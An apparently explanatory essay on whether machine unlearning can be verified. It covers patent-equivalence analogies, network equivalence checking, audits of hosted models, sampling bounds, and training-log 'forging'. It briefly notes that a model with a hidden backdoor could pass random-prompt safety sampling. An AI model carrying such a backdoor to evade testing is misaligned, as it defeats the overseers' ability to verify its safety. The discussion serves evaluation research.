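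In 2017, the United Kingdom's Supreme Court set out three questions in a dispute between the drug companies Eli Lilly and Actavis. The first is whether a variant achieves substantially the same result as the invention in substantially the same way. The second is whether a skilled reader who knew that the result was the same would find it obvious that the variant works in substantially the same way. The third is whether that reader would still conclude that the patent owner meant the exact wording to be essential. A variant outside the literal wording infringes if the answers are yes, yes and no. A British case summary, *Graver Tank and Manufacturing Co Inc v Linde Air Products Co*, lists the judgment among those citing the American one.

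The last question also applies to a forget set. If someone asks for their telephone number to be removed, the exact wording is essential, because a different number reveals nothing about them. It isn't essential in a request to remove a weapon recipe, because another recipe could do the same harm.

### Four networks without the listed sums

These judgments concern welding flux, dye, pistons, medicines and microchips, not unlearning, so applying their tests to a trained network is an analogy with no legal authority.

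Suppose a developer starts with a network that adds modulo 113 and wants to remove that ability, using a forget set of 1,277 of the 12,769 possible sums. The table compares four possible outcomes with the original network. In all four, the network no longer reliably answers the sums in the forget set.

| Altered network | Correct answers across the whole table | Equivalent to the original under function-way-result? | Is the ability to add gone? |
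|---|---|---|---|
| Adds as before, except on the listed sums | 90% | Probably | No |
| Replies "I don't know" to every sum, with the method for adding still in its weights | 0% | No, because the result differs | No, only suppressed |
| Looks up answers in a memorised table that omits the listed sums | 90% | Probably not, because the way differs | Not for the sums in its table |
| Guesses | About 0.9% | No | Yes |

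The test is useful for the first network, which would pass a literal comparison with the forget set. It also correctly distinguishes the last network from the original. But it would clear the other two, even though one may recover the skill after a little more training and the other still gives most of the answers.

The result is the easiest part of the test to apply, because a tester can measure it. The tester still has to decide how close the results must be, and patent law has no general figure. Klarquist describes a 2012 case in which the court had interpreted "substantially all" as at least 90%, and a product at 85% still infringed as an equivalent. A similar margin might suit modular addition. It might not suit a dangerous capability, because a model that gives a working recipe once in ten attempts may be almost as useful to a patient attacker as one that always does.

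A tester can judge whether a network works in a similar way only by knowing how it produces its answers, and nobody has a complete account of this for large models. Even with such an account, requiring a similar way would be a poor safety rule. Patent law requires it so that rivals remain free to achieve the same result by other means, but a government worried about chemical weapons has no reason to allow a model another route to the same weapon. Barez and colleagues warn that unlearning may leave such routes open.

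Knowing the way a network gets its answers is still useful as evidence, because it helps a tester better predict what the network will do with inputs that nobody has tried. The original network and the one with the memorised table give the same answers to most sums, but a method for adding is more likely than a table to help with new tasks, such as adding three numbers.

The reverse doctrine applies naturally to example deletion. A network retrained without 50 + 40 still gives 90, which literally matches an item in the forget set. The match doesn't count against the deletion, because the way the network reaches the answer should decide the matter, and here the answer comes from other sums.

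### Writing down the function

In a patent case, courts look for the function of each element first in the claim and the patent's description of the invention, and they hold the parties to what they find there. Bloomberg Government mentions a November 2025 decision in which the patent owner lost because its expert contradicted the patent's account of the function. A forget set doesn't describe a function, so someone has to write a description before applying the test, and several descriptions can fit the same examples.

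A broad description also makes more things look equivalent. In a 2014 case in Klarquist's digest, the appeals court overturned a jury's verdict of equivalence and held that the "security" in the accused product wasn't equivalent to the claimed encryption. Encryption is only one of many ways to provide security. Likewise, if we describe a removed skill only as "helps with biology", a model that explains vaccination does the same job as one that explains how to grow a virus.

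Klarquist explains how a court can test whether a claim of equivalence reaches too far. The court imagines a wider patent claim that would literally cover the accused product, then asks whether the patent office could have granted it. If the wider claim would also cover earlier technology, the owner can't use equivalence to reach the accused product. A developer could similarly list the abilities a model should keep and check whether the description of the capability to be removed covers any of them. For the modular sums, the description "addition with any modulus" would fail if the model should still be able to tell the time, which uses modular addition.

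The *Festo* rule is harder to transfer because the incentives are reversed. A patent applicant wants broad claims, and an examiner pushes for narrower ones. A developer who has to show that a model lacks a capability benefits from a narrow description of the capability, which is easier to satisfy, so an outside examiner would have to push for a broader one. A public record of changes would still help by showing whether the developer had removed part of the description after the model failed a test on it.

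### Elements and the burden of proof

Element-by-element comparison has no counterpart inside a network. An inventor divides an invention into elements when writing the claims, but training produces billions of numbers with no such division. In practice, researchers compare networks by their overall behaviour, a kind of comparison the U.S. Supreme Court ruled out for patents in 1997. Bloomberg Government reports that the Federal Circuit applied this rule in December 2025, when it rejected an argument based on a product's "overall mechanism".

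A developer could instead divide the description of the capability into steps, perhaps six for growing a virus, and test each one separately. But under patent law, a product that lacks one claimed element and has no equivalent for it doesn't infringe. By that rule, a model that had lost one of the six steps would count as safe, though it could still help with the other five. Even one remaining step could be enough for the user in Bogen and colleagues' example, who needs a model to supply only one missing detail. A safety test would have to consider how much the remaining steps help someone, which depends on what that person already knows.

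The burden of proof would also have to change. A patent owner has to prove equivalence, so weak evidence favours the accused company. If the same rule applied to unlearning, a model would pass whenever nobody could show that the capability was still there, and the least understood models would pass most easily. The rule is reasonable in a dispute over money between two companies, but when a model might help someone make a weapon, it makes more sense to require the developer to provide evidence that the capability is gone.

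Replacing the function-way-result test with the insubstantial-differences test wouldn't avoid these problems. The Supreme Court observed in 1997 that function-way-result may suit machines but often suits other products and processes poorly, and that insubstantial-differences gives little guidance on which differences are insubstantial. According to Klarquist, the Federal Circuit noted in a 2017 case comparing silver oxide with manganese dioxide that a chemical may pass the function-way-result test but fail the insubstantial-differences test. A neural network differs from a simple machine at least as much as a chemical process does, and researchers haven't settled which differences between two sets of weights matter.

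### One product afterwards or every input beforehand

Even with a perfect description of the function, a larger difference would remain, because a court compares one existing product with the text of one patent. The judge in *Graver Tank* had to decide whether one flux was equivalent to the claimed one, and could see both in use. He didn't have to identify every other metal that might replace magnesium, because Linde could sue again if another company tried a different one.

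A developer who publishes a model's weights needs assurance about every prompt and every kind of further training that someone might try. A tester can check all 12,769 sums modulo 113, but can't check all of the about 10^143 possible 100-character prompts made of just lower-case letters and spaces. A court judges equivalence as of the time of infringement, so it can take a new substitute into account, but a developer has to decide before publication, when nobody has invented some of the methods that attackers will use.

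Courts can also correct their mistakes more easily than developers of open-weight models can. Intel appealed the $675 million award and won, but a developer who wrongly concludes that a capability is gone can't recall the copies of the model.

The comparison works better for the outputs of a hosted model. When Li, Wang and colleagues trained a model not to give a certain answer, it gave a paraphrase instead. A reviewer could easily recognise the paraphrase as equivalent without a theory of how the network works internally. A court ignores the copyist's intentions, so it also doesn't matter that nobody meant the model to evade the list.

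A provider can compare each such answer with a written policy and correct the filter when it makes a mistake. This resembles how a court works, since a court can also reconsider after new cases arise. The function-way-result test may therefore be more useful to a company that controls how people use its model than to one that claims to have removed a capability. Even then, the provider should drop the "way" requirement for dangerous material, since a recipe that uses different chemicals can be just as harmful.

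### Banning substances that nobody has listed

American drug law is closer to the problem of capability removal, because it covers substances that don't appear on any list. A chemist can alter a banned drug slightly and sell the new substance before the authorities ban it by name. Federal law therefore also covers "controlled substance analogues", defined in 21 U.S.C. § 802(32). An analogue has a chemical structure substantially similar to that of a drug in one of the two strictest legal categories. Courts have generally also required a similar or stronger effect on the central nervous system, or evidence that the seller intended or advertised one. The law treats an analogue meant for human consumption like a drug in the strictest category.

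This rule is based on a substance's effect, which corresponds to the result in patent law, and on its structure, which is a rough guide to how the substance works. A developer could write a similar rule for a model's outputs, covering any text that resembles a listed recipe and gives comparable help. A rule that compared the structure of networks would be much less reliable. Two networks that start from different random weights can both learn to add and still end up with very different weights. A network that can still add but refuses to may be nearly identical to the original.

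The analogue rule is also vague because chemistry has no agreed threshold at which two structures become "substantially similar", so experts can disagree about the same pair of molecules. A seller can look up a listed drug but may not know how a jury will classify a new one. Black made much the same objection to the doctrine of equivalents, but a mistake about an analogue can lead to prison.

In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), a case about drugs sold as "bath salts", the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove what the defendant knew. They must show either that he knew the substance was legally controlled or that, even without knowing the law, he knew the substance's identity and the features that made it an analogue. The Court said such a requirement eases concerns about vagueness.

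Proof of knowledge can't play the same role in a test of a network, because the tester wants to know what the model can do, not whether the developer deserves punishment. A developer also needs a clear answer before release. A safety rule would therefore have to replace "substantially similar" with something measurable, such as a minimum amount of training needed to recover the capability. That amount would depend on the training data and method, so the rule would have to specify those too.

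## How software verification tests for equivalence, and whether the test scales

Software engineers have a measurable alternative to "substantially similar". They call two programs functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every allowed input, exactly or within a stated tolerance. An engineer who replaces a slow program with a faster one needs the two to be equivalent because other people rely on the outputs. Unlike a patent court, the engineer doesn't care whether the new program works the same way.

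Suppose one program adds the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time, and another calculates n(n + 1)/2. For n = 4, both give 10. Testing a million values would still leave infinitely many untested, but a short proof covers them all. Both programs give 1 when n = 1, and each time n rises by one, both outputs rise by the new value of n, so the outputs are always equal.

### Why no procedure works for every program

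A person can find that proof, but no automatic procedure can settle the question for every pair of programs. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. A perfect equivalence checker could decide this. For any program P and input x, one can write a program A that runs P on x and then prints 0, and a program B that only prints 0. A and B are equivalent exactly when P stops on x, so checking their equivalence would also determine whether P stops.

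Henry Gordon Rice published a more general result in 1953. Under Rice's theorem, no procedure can test every program for a property of what it computes, unless all programs have that property or none does. The theorem would apply to "can write malware" if someone defined it exactly.

Rice's theorem does not apply to a neural network of fixed size, because the network always stops and a computer can represent only finitely many inputs to it. A tester with unlimited time could run every input through two networks and compare the outputs. For addition modulo 113, there are only 12,769 possible inputs, so testing them all is a complete proof of whether the networks are equivalent. A language model also has finitely many inputs if the length of its prompts and replies is limited. If it can run code and store notes without limit, the theorem applies again.

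Even when the number of cases is finite, checking them can take far too much computation. Most verification tools handle networks built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Once the set of units that output zero is fixed, the rest of the network is simple arithmetic that a tool can analyse quickly. But n units allow up to 2ⁿ such sets, or about 2 × 10²⁵ for 84 units. Good tools skip most of them, though the number left can still grow exponentially with n.

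### Three definitions of equivalence

Let f and f′ be two networks and I the set of allowed inputs. Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, set out several definitions, including these:

- Exact equivalence: f(x) = f′(x) for every x in I.
- ε-equivalence: ‖f(x) − f′(x)‖ < ε for every x in I. The bars measure the distance between the outputs, for example the largest difference in any one of them.
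- Top-1 equivalence: argmax f(x) = argmax f′(x) for every x in I, where argmax picks out the largest output.

Suppose each network has two outputs, the probabilities of helping with a request and of refusing it. The table compares the networks on three requests, with ε = 0.05. Two networks are not equivalent if they fail the test on even one request.

| Original (help, refuse) | Altered (help, refuse) | Exactly equal? | Within 0.05? | Same top output? |
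|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51, 0.49 | 0.49, 0.51 | No | Yes | No |
| 0.40, 0.60 | 0.01, 0.99 | No | No | Yes |
| 0.01, 0.99 | 0.04, 0.96 | No | Yes | Yes |

Language models usually choose words at random according to their probabilities, so the less likely output matters too. On the second request, the original helps 40 times as often as the altered network, yet the two still count as top-1 equivalent. On the third, the altered network helps four times as often as the original and still meets both approximate definitions. An attacker who can repeat the request would need about 25 attempts on average to get help, instead of 100. A tolerance that is harmless in an image classifier may therefore be too loose for dangerous requests.

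Eleftheriadis and colleagues also point out that ε-equivalence may not be transitive. If network A is ε-equivalent to network B, and B to network C, A may not be ε-equivalent to C. The Supreme Court noted this problem with tolerances in *Graver Tank*. Exact and top-1 equivalence are transitive.

### Why a proof of equivalence is hard

Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, proved that checking ε-equivalence is coNP-complete for ReLU networks. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution can be checked quickly, however hard it is to find. Finding an input on which two networks differ by at least ε is in NP, because a proposed input can be checked by running both networks and comparing their outputs. It is also NP-complete, meaning it is at least as hard as any other problem in NP. Proving equivalence is the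 opposite task, showing that no such input exists, and is therefore coNP-complete.

The proof starts from a known NP-complete problem, deciding whether some allowed input makes a single network's output meet certain conditions. Teuber and colleagues build a second network from a copy of the first and an encoding of the conditions. The two networks differ by at least ε on some input only if the original network can meet the conditions. A fast equivalence checker would therefore solve the NP-complete problem quickly.

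Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Revisiting Differential Verification* that top-1 equivalence is equally hard. No known method is fast on every problem of this kind, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. These results concern the worst case, so some pairs of networks may still be easy to check.

Unlearning has the same asymmetry. A tester needs only one working prompt to show that a capability remains, but has to rule out every prompt to show that it is gone.

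### What solvers managed in 2022

Eleftheriadis and colleagues used an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a list of logical and arithmetical conditions. They wrote both networks as such conditions. For a ReLU unit with incoming total z and output h, the condition is

(z ≥ 0 and h = z) or (z < 0 and h = 0).

They then added the condition that the two networks' outputs differ. If the solver finds values that satisfy all the conditions, it has found an input for which the networks give different outputs. If it proves that no such values exist, the networks are equivalent.

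On a laptop, the solver took 24 to 26 minutes to confirm that a network for reading handwritten digits, with about 5.6 million weights, was equivalent to an exact copy of itself. Pairs of different networks were much harder to check. Eleftheriadis and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to detect three or more consecutive 1s in a ten-bit string. The solver proved top-1 equivalence for a pair with 457 and 437 weights in about three minutes, but for larger pairs it either found a disagreement or ran out of time or memory. There are only 1,024 ten-bit strings, so if no other inputs matter, running all of them through both networks would have been quicker.

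The most informative test used a digit-recognition network of 7,960 weights. When the researchers altered one weight, the solver proved ε-equivalence in 30 seconds, with generous tolerances, but couldn't determine top-1 equivalence within its ten-minute limit. When they altered two weights, it couldn't determine either kind of equivalence within the limit. A longer limit might have helped, but unlearning methods typically alter many more than two weights.

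Finding disagreements was easier. The solver usually found one between two differently designed digit-reading networks within two minutes, even when they had tens of thousands of weights. Most such solvers can't handle exponentials, which the softmax function uses to turn scores into probabilities. Standard transformers use softmax in every attention layer, so a developer would have to replace or approximate it before using this method on a language model.

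### Following the difference between two networks

A tool can often bound the difference between two similar networks more tightly by calculating it layer by layer, which researchers call differential verification. Suppose one network multiplies an input by 0.50 and the other by 0.51, and the input lies between 0 and 10. The outputs lie between 0 and 5 and between 0 and 5.1. These ranges alone show only that the outputs differ by at most 5.1. Calculating the difference directly gives 0.01 times the input, which is at most 0.1.

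The 2024 paper by Teuber and colleagues introduced VeryDiff, a tool that works this way. They tested it on networks that had been compressed by removing some weights, which is called pruning. On networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, VeryDiff proved ε-equivalence in 150 cases, compared with 121 for the best of the other tools. On digit-reading networks, it proved it in 352 cases, compared with 175.

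Following the difference didn't help with top-1 equivalence. If a network is almost evenly divided between two answers, even a tiny difference could change its choice. Pruned networks nearly always disagree with the original somewhere, so a proof over a large range of inputs is usually impossible anyway. The paper therefore proposes a weaker definition, which requires the same top answer only where the original network gives that answer a probability of at least δ. With δ = 0.9, the top answer's score before softmax must exceed every other score by at least

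ln(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.2.

If the tool proves that the altered network changes each of these gaps by less than 2.2, the top answer stays the same. On small networks that classify particle collisions at CERN, VeryDiff proved this kind of equivalence in 77 cases, compared with 18 for a leading general-purpose tool. The guarantee depends on the original network's confidence, which can be high even when the network is wrong.

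### Certificates that allow some exceptions

Accepting a small share of exceptions also makes the problem easier. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) certifies that two networks differ by at most ε on at least a share γ of the inputs in a region. With γ = 0.9999, they may differ by more than ε on up to one input in 10,000.

SimCert first calculates upper and lower bounds on the difference between the networks, as other differential tools do. It then uses Bernstein's inequality to bound how often the difference can exceed ε. Earlier work used Hoeffding's inequality, which depends only on the range of possible values. Bernstein's inequality also uses their variance, so it gives a stronger guarantee when the networks are almost always close. In a small worked example, the share of inputs guaranteed to stay within ε rose from 13.9% to 23.6%. A direct calculation from the same bounds gives about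 78%, so even the better guarantee can be very conservative.

The largest network tested had five layers of 2,048 neurons and classified the small photographs in CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues compared it with pruned copies while varying 30 of a photograph's 1,024 pixels. With 1% pruning and ε = 0.015, the 99.99% certificate covered changes of up to 0.50 to each varied pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. An older tool covered changes of up to 0.46 with no exceptions. Verification can therefore work on a network of this size if the two versions are similar and most of the input stays fixed.

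### How far this is from a language model

That network has roughly 20 million weights, and a language model with 7 billion has about 300 times as many. Differences in how the two networks work are probably a bigger obstacle than size. SimCert handles networks that pass information straight from one layer to the next, and Li and colleagues leave transformers to future work. A language model also runs once for every token it writes and uses each token as input for the next, so a small early difference can make two replies diverge.

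A language model's user can enter any prompt, rather than changing only 30 pixels of an image. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, different prompts of 100 tokens. A certificate that allowed exceptions for 0.01% of them would exempt about 10⁴⁶⁶ prompts. Almost all strings of random tokens are gibberish, so the exceptions could include every prompt that makes sense.

Differential tools also need networks with similar weights, and VeryDiff's advantage may shrink as the weights become less similar. These tools therefore suit comparing a model with a slightly pruned copy, but not with a model retrained from scratch, which is the most important comparison for unlearning. A retrained model's weights usually differ greatly from the original's, even where the two models behave alike.

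### Comparing samples of text

Testers who can't prove equivalence can compare samples of outputs instead. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applies this method to companies that offer other developers' models through an online service. A company may compress a model to save money without telling its customers, who can't inspect the weights. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether the two sets of replies could have come from the same model.

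The test works as follows:

1. Collect several replies to each prompt from both the trusted copy and the service.
2. Measure the similarity of two replies to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token. "The red cat" and "the red dog" match in two positions out of three.
3. Calculate the average similarity within each set and between the sets, and combine them:

   distance = (average within the trusted set) + (average within the service's set) − 2 × (average between the sets).

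4. Calculate the same distance many times between two sets that both come from the trusted copy. If fewer than 5% of these distances are as large as the one in step 3, conclude that the service is running something different.

Suppose two replies from the same set match in 20 positions on average, but two from different sets match in only 14. The distance is 20 + 20 − 2 × 14 = 12. If the models were the same, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be near zero.

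In trials with 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test had a median success rate of 77.4% in detecting compression and watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern in the text). In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues then audited 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models and were run by nine companies. Eleven of the services gave replies that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

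Passing the test doesn't prove that two models are the same. Suppose one model outputs "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability, and another outputs "yes no" or "no yes" with equal probability. At each position, both models output "yes" half the time. The test compares replies position by position, so the true distance is zero even though the models never give the same reply. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and chose the measure because it detects ordinary changes with few samples.

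The test may also be too sensitive for unlearning. Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model on computer code and then compared it with the original on Wikipedia passages. The test detected the change more than half the time after only 42 training steps. Gao and colleagues suggest this may matter for unlearning, because training is hard to confine to one kind of text. An unlearned model could therefore fail an equality test on ordinary prompts while remaining just as useful.

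### Checking that a provider runs the promised model

A tester with the same weights as the provider could repeat the calculation instead of comparing samples, but the results may not match exactly even when the models are identical. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model received the same prompt 1,000 times, always chose the most likely next token, and produced 80 different replies. Computers round off numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can slightly change the total. That order depends on the hardware and on how many other requests the computer is handling.

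Karvonen and colleagues' method allows for this rounding. The provider and the tester agree on the seed for the random numbers used to choose tokens. For each possible token, the tester calculates

score = (model's score for the token) + (temperature) × (random number from the seed),

where temperature sets how much chance affects the choice. The token with the highest score should be the one the provider sent. Suppose "cat" scores 5.00 and "dog" 4.98, but the provider sent "dog". A gap of 0.02 could come from rounding, while a gap of 3 would suggest a different model or different settings.

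In the experiments, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. After 300 tokens, the method could distinguish almost perfectly between a model and a copy compressed to four bits per weight. Cryptography offers stronger proof that a provider ran a given calculation, but it is very slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply from a model of 13 billion weights would take about 23 days of preparation and another 18 days for the proof itself.

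This kind of check could help a regulator who has tested a hosted model and wants to know whether the company is still running the same one. It can't establish whether the model has a dangerous capability, because a perfect copy of a dangerous model would pass it.

### What 3,000 safe replies establish

A tester can also look for the capability directly by sending hazardous prompts and counting the replies that help. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 prompts independently at random from some large collection and gets no harmful reply. If the true rate of harmful replies is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the largest rate that the result leaves plausible:

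p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001.

The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is at most about 0.1%. In general, n prompts without a failure give a limit of about 3/n, so a limit of one in a million requires about 3 million prompts. A service that receives 10 million such prompts a day could give up to 10,000 harmful replies a day and still meet the 0.1% limit.

The limit applies only to prompts drawn in the same way from the same collection. An attacker searches for prompts that work, and may find one that this sampling would almost never draw. For the same reason, a model with a hidden backdoor could pass the test. The calculation also assumes that the tester recognises every harmful reply, which is difficult if a reply supplies one missing step that looks harmless by itself.

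Sampling is still useful for a hosted model with filters. The harmful replies that ordinary users receive may be what the company most needs to measure, and it can draw prompts from real use. For published weights, a low rate of harmful replies to ordinary prompts matters much less, because one attacker who finds a reliable prompt can use it indefinitely.

### Capability removal as a specification

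Verification needs a specification, an exact statement of what a program should do. VeryDiff's developers call writing one for a neural network "a difficult problem, that is at most partially solved". They consider equivalence one of the easier properties to specify because the original network serves as the specification for the new one.

Capability removal needs two networks for comparison. Let M be the original model, M̂ the unlearned one, and G an ignorant reference, which never learned the capability from any example. Let R be the inputs on which the model should stay the same, and T the inputs that call for the removed capability. The specification is:

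- Retention: ‖M̂(x) − M(x)‖ < ε_R for every x in R.
- Removal: ‖M̂(x) − G(x)‖ < ε_T for every x in T.

This compares single models, whereas (ε, δ)-unlearning compares the probabilities of getting different models when training is repeated.

For the small network that adds modulo 113, T could be all 12,769 sums, so a tester could check the removal condition completely. For larger inputs, a verification tool could in principle prove either condition over a defined region, or a sampling test could estimate how often the condition fails. Either method can also find counterexamples. But someone has to supply the rest of the specification, and each part raises a dispute discussed earlier.

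The target inputs are the hardest part to specify. A forget set contains only some of them, and a solver can't use a description like "every request whose answer would help someone make a weapon". The specification puts no limits on inputs outside both T and R. If T contains only English questions, a model can meet the removal condition and still answer the same questions in French. It can also meet the retention condition after losing its medical knowledge if R leaves out medicine.

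The two sets can also overlap, as they do when a vaccine researcher and an attacker ask the same question. M̂ then has to stay close to both M and G, which is possible only if

‖M(x) − G(x)‖ < ε_R + ε_T.

Suppose M gives the right answer a probability of 0.90, G gives it 0.25, and both tolerances are 0.10. The gap of 0.65 is larger than the two tolerances combined (0.20), so no model can meet both conditions. A better unlearning method can't resolve this conflict because it is in the specification. The developer has to choose which condition applies to the question.

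The developer also has to train G, the ignorant model. This requires identifying all the examples to exclude, or at least a filter that catches nearly all of them, as O'Brien and colleagues tried to do for biology. But a developer who has a good G could publish it instead. The comparison is more useful if G takes less compute to train than the model the developer wants to release, as a small model trained on filtered text would. However, small and large models differ in many harmless ways, so the large model might fail the removal condition only because it writes better sentences.

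VeryDiff's weaker definition of equivalence, which ignores inputs where the reference model is unsure, would work for testing retention but not removal. On a four-option question about a hazardous subject, a reference model without that knowledge might give each option about 25% probability. The definition applies only where the reference model's confidence is at least 50%, so it would not constrain the unlearned model's answers to these questions.

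### Equality with a reference and absence of a capability

A model can match a reference without lacking the capability, and vice versa. A network retrained without 1,277 of the 12,769 modular sums exactly matches the reference for example deletion, but it can still add. A network that answers 0 to every sum is right on 113 of them, or one in 113, the same rate as guessing. It has lost the ability to add, but it doesn't match a reference network that spreads its probability across all 113 answers.

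If a model matches an ignorant reference, it does no better than the reference on the inputs compared, within the tolerance. The reference may still do well, since even an ignorant model may add modulo 113 correctly if the prompt gives the rule.

Absence can have its own specification, without a reference:

help(M̂(x)) ≤ h for every x in T,

where "help" measures how much a reply contributes to the harmful task and h is the most that a developer will accept. This is closer to what a government wants to know. It also requires an exact measure of help, which depends on what the user already knows, so the problem moves from finding a reference to defining harm.

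Neither specification covers further training. Lee and colleagues' bilingual network gave almost the same outputs as one that had never trained on Korean, yet it learned Korean much faster. For published weights, the removal condition would have to hold after training as well. If t is a training run and B the largest amount of computing an attacker can afford, the requirement becomes

‖t(M̂)(x) − t(G)(x)‖ < ε_T for every x in T and every t that costs at most B.

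The verification tools described here take the weights as fixed, so they can't check this. Testers can try a selection of training runs, as they do with prompts, but the calculation for 3,000 prompts doesn't apply because it needs a random sample, and nobody knows the distribution of attackers' future training runs.

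## What the weights can show about what a model can do

A tester can't try every prompt or every way of training a model further, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model has all of its weights. Everything a model has learned is stored in its weights, so inspecting them might answer questions that testing its outputs can't. A regulator could check that a dangerous skill is gone, or that a developer deleted the listed examples, but only if someone can tell from the weights what a model can do or which data produced it.

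### Different weights for the same function

Here is a network with one input, x, and two hidden ReLU units:

output = 3 × ReLU(2x) − 5 × ReLU(x − 1).

For x = 4, the first unit gives 8 and the second gives 3, so the output is 24 − 15 = 9. Swapping the units changes the order of the weights in the file but not the output. Multiplying the first unit's input weight by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 gives 0.3 × ReLU(20x), which still contributes 24. Any positive factor works, so the original and rescaled weights can be arbitrarily far apart and still produce the same output.

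Ten hidden units can be ordered in 10 × 9 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 ways without changing the network's output for any input. A layer of 2,048 units can be ordered in about 10^5,894 ways.

The distance between two sets of weights is therefore a poor measure of how differently two networks behave. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) points out that some researchers have nevertheless judged unlearning by how close the weights are to those of a retrained model. A tester could put the units in a standard order and scale before comparing the weights, but networks that start from different random weights would usually still differ.

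Comparing one model's weights before and after unlearning is easier because its units normally stay in the same positions. Even then, the size of the change alone doesn't show whether the skill is gone, since a small change may be enough to make the model refuse every question and a large one may leave the skill intact.

### The same weights from different data

The weights are also a poor record of the training data. Thudi and colleagues compare a network to a Lego castle built with bricks borrowed from friends. Suppose two friends lent identical bricks and the builder used only one of them. If the friend whose brick is in the castle wants it back, the builder can return the other brick and leave the castle alone. They show that a developer can make a similar substitution even when no two training examples are identical.

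Each step of training uses a small batch of examples. For each example, the computer calculates a gradient, which gives the change in the error for a small change in each weight. It then updates the weights:

new weights = old weights − (learning rate) × (average gradient of the batch).

A training update depends only on the average of the gradients in a batch. If three examples have gradients of 2, 4 and 6 for some weight, the average is 4, and a batch with gradients of 3, 4 and 5 produces the same update to that weight. Suppose the first batch contains an example that someone wants deleted and the second doesn't. The developer can leave the model unchanged and record the second batch in the training log instead of the first, which Thudi and colleagues call forging.

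A real network has far more than one weight, so two batches rarely match exactly. But a close match is enough, because a verifier who repeats a training step has to allow for rounding errors. Larger batches make close matches easier to find. If single examples' updates have a total variance of σ², and a batch has b examples, the probability that the batch's update is at least ε away from the overall average is at most

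σ² / (bε²).

With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, this limit is 10% for batches of 1,000 and 1% for batches of 10,000. Most large batches therefore produce nearly the same update, so one can replace another.

Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network that reads handwritten digits. For a training step that had used a given image, they drew random batches without that image and kept the batch whose update was closest to the original. With batches of 1,000, the forged weights differed from the real ones by about 10⁻⁶. When they drew replacements from only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images, the difference was still below 10⁻⁴. A developer could therefore pretend to have deleted a large part of the data.

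The number of gradient calculations needed for forging is the number of deleted examples, times the number of passes through the data, times the number of batches tried at each step. Deleting one example with ten passes and 100 batches tried per step takes 1,000 calculations, however large the dataset is. Retraining a small network for ten passes on 60,000 images in batches of 1,000 would take only 600 steps, so forging would save no computation. For a model that took a million steps to train, forging would take about a thousandth as much computation as retraining.

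The weights therefore can't prove that a developer deleted an example, and neither can a log that the developer could edit. Thudi and colleagues conclude that deletion depends on the procedure the developer used, so an outsider has to audit that procedure. They suggest cryptographic proofs of which calculations the developer ran, though these are still very slow for large models. A stricter verifier might catch the forgery they describe, but they expect better ones to follow.

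Thudi and colleagues also argue that researchers shouldn't define unlearning by resemblance to a retrained model. This is convincing if the definition only requires that some training run without the example could have produced the weights, since a developer could then do nothing and claim success. It is less convincing against (ε, δ)-unlearning, which compares how probable each result is, because forging relies on choosing batches deliberately, whereas training normally draws them at random. They reply that a developer could rig the draw to match the probabilities too. The definition still works if it specifies how training must choose its batches, but someone has to check that the developer followed the rule.

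Forging matters much less for capability removal, because editing a training log doesn't change what the model can do. A network that can add modulo 113 can do so whichever sums it was trained on.

### Deleting examples without the remaining data

Even an honest developer may be unable to work out the right weights from the model alone. Many unlearning methods, including simple gradient ascent, use only the trained model and the forget set. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, prove that for some ways of training, these two don't contain enough information to determine the right weights.

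Their simplest example is a learner that finds a threshold. It receives numbers labelled positive or negative, with all the positives larger than all the negatives, and stores only the smallest number labelled positive. A dataset with positive examples at 40, 50 and 90 produces the same model, 40, as one with positive examples at 40, 80 and 90. Retraining without the example at 40 would give 50 for the first dataset and 80 for the second. An unlearning method that receives only the model and the deleted example gets identical information in both cases, so it can't reliably give the right answer in both.

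A model that stores an average has the same problem. The average of 1 and −1 is zero, and so is the average of three 1s and three −1s. Deleting a single 1 changes the first average to −1 and the second to −0.2.

Radić and colleagues also calculate how much information a model must store to make deletion possible. Suppose a threshold learner's dataset has n examples drawn from N possible positions, and the developer must be able to delete up to m examples, where m is at most half of n. For a suitable distribution of datasets, the ordinary model contains log₂(N/n) bits of information about its data, and a model that supports exact deletion needs at least m times as much. With 1,000 examples, 1,024,000 positions and up to 100 deletions, the ordinary model contains 10 bits and the model that supports deletion needs at least 1,000. If the method may give the wrong threshold up to 10% of the time,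 the minimum is still about 853 bits.

This doesn't rule out every method that works without the remaining data. A model that memorised its whole training set would contain all the information needed, and large neural networks memorise a lot. Radić and colleagues leave open whether an unlearning method could use what those networks memorise, and they haven't worked out their limits for modern designs. They note that existing methods can succeed when the request is easy, when training is stable, when other data can replace the missing data, or when the standard is weaker than matching a retrained model.

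A developer who expects deletion requests has a good reason to keep the remaining data or saved checkpoints, as the sharding method of Bourtoule and colleagues requires. Someone who has only downloaded the weights usually has neither. If they claim to have matched a retrained model, they should explain where they got the missing information.

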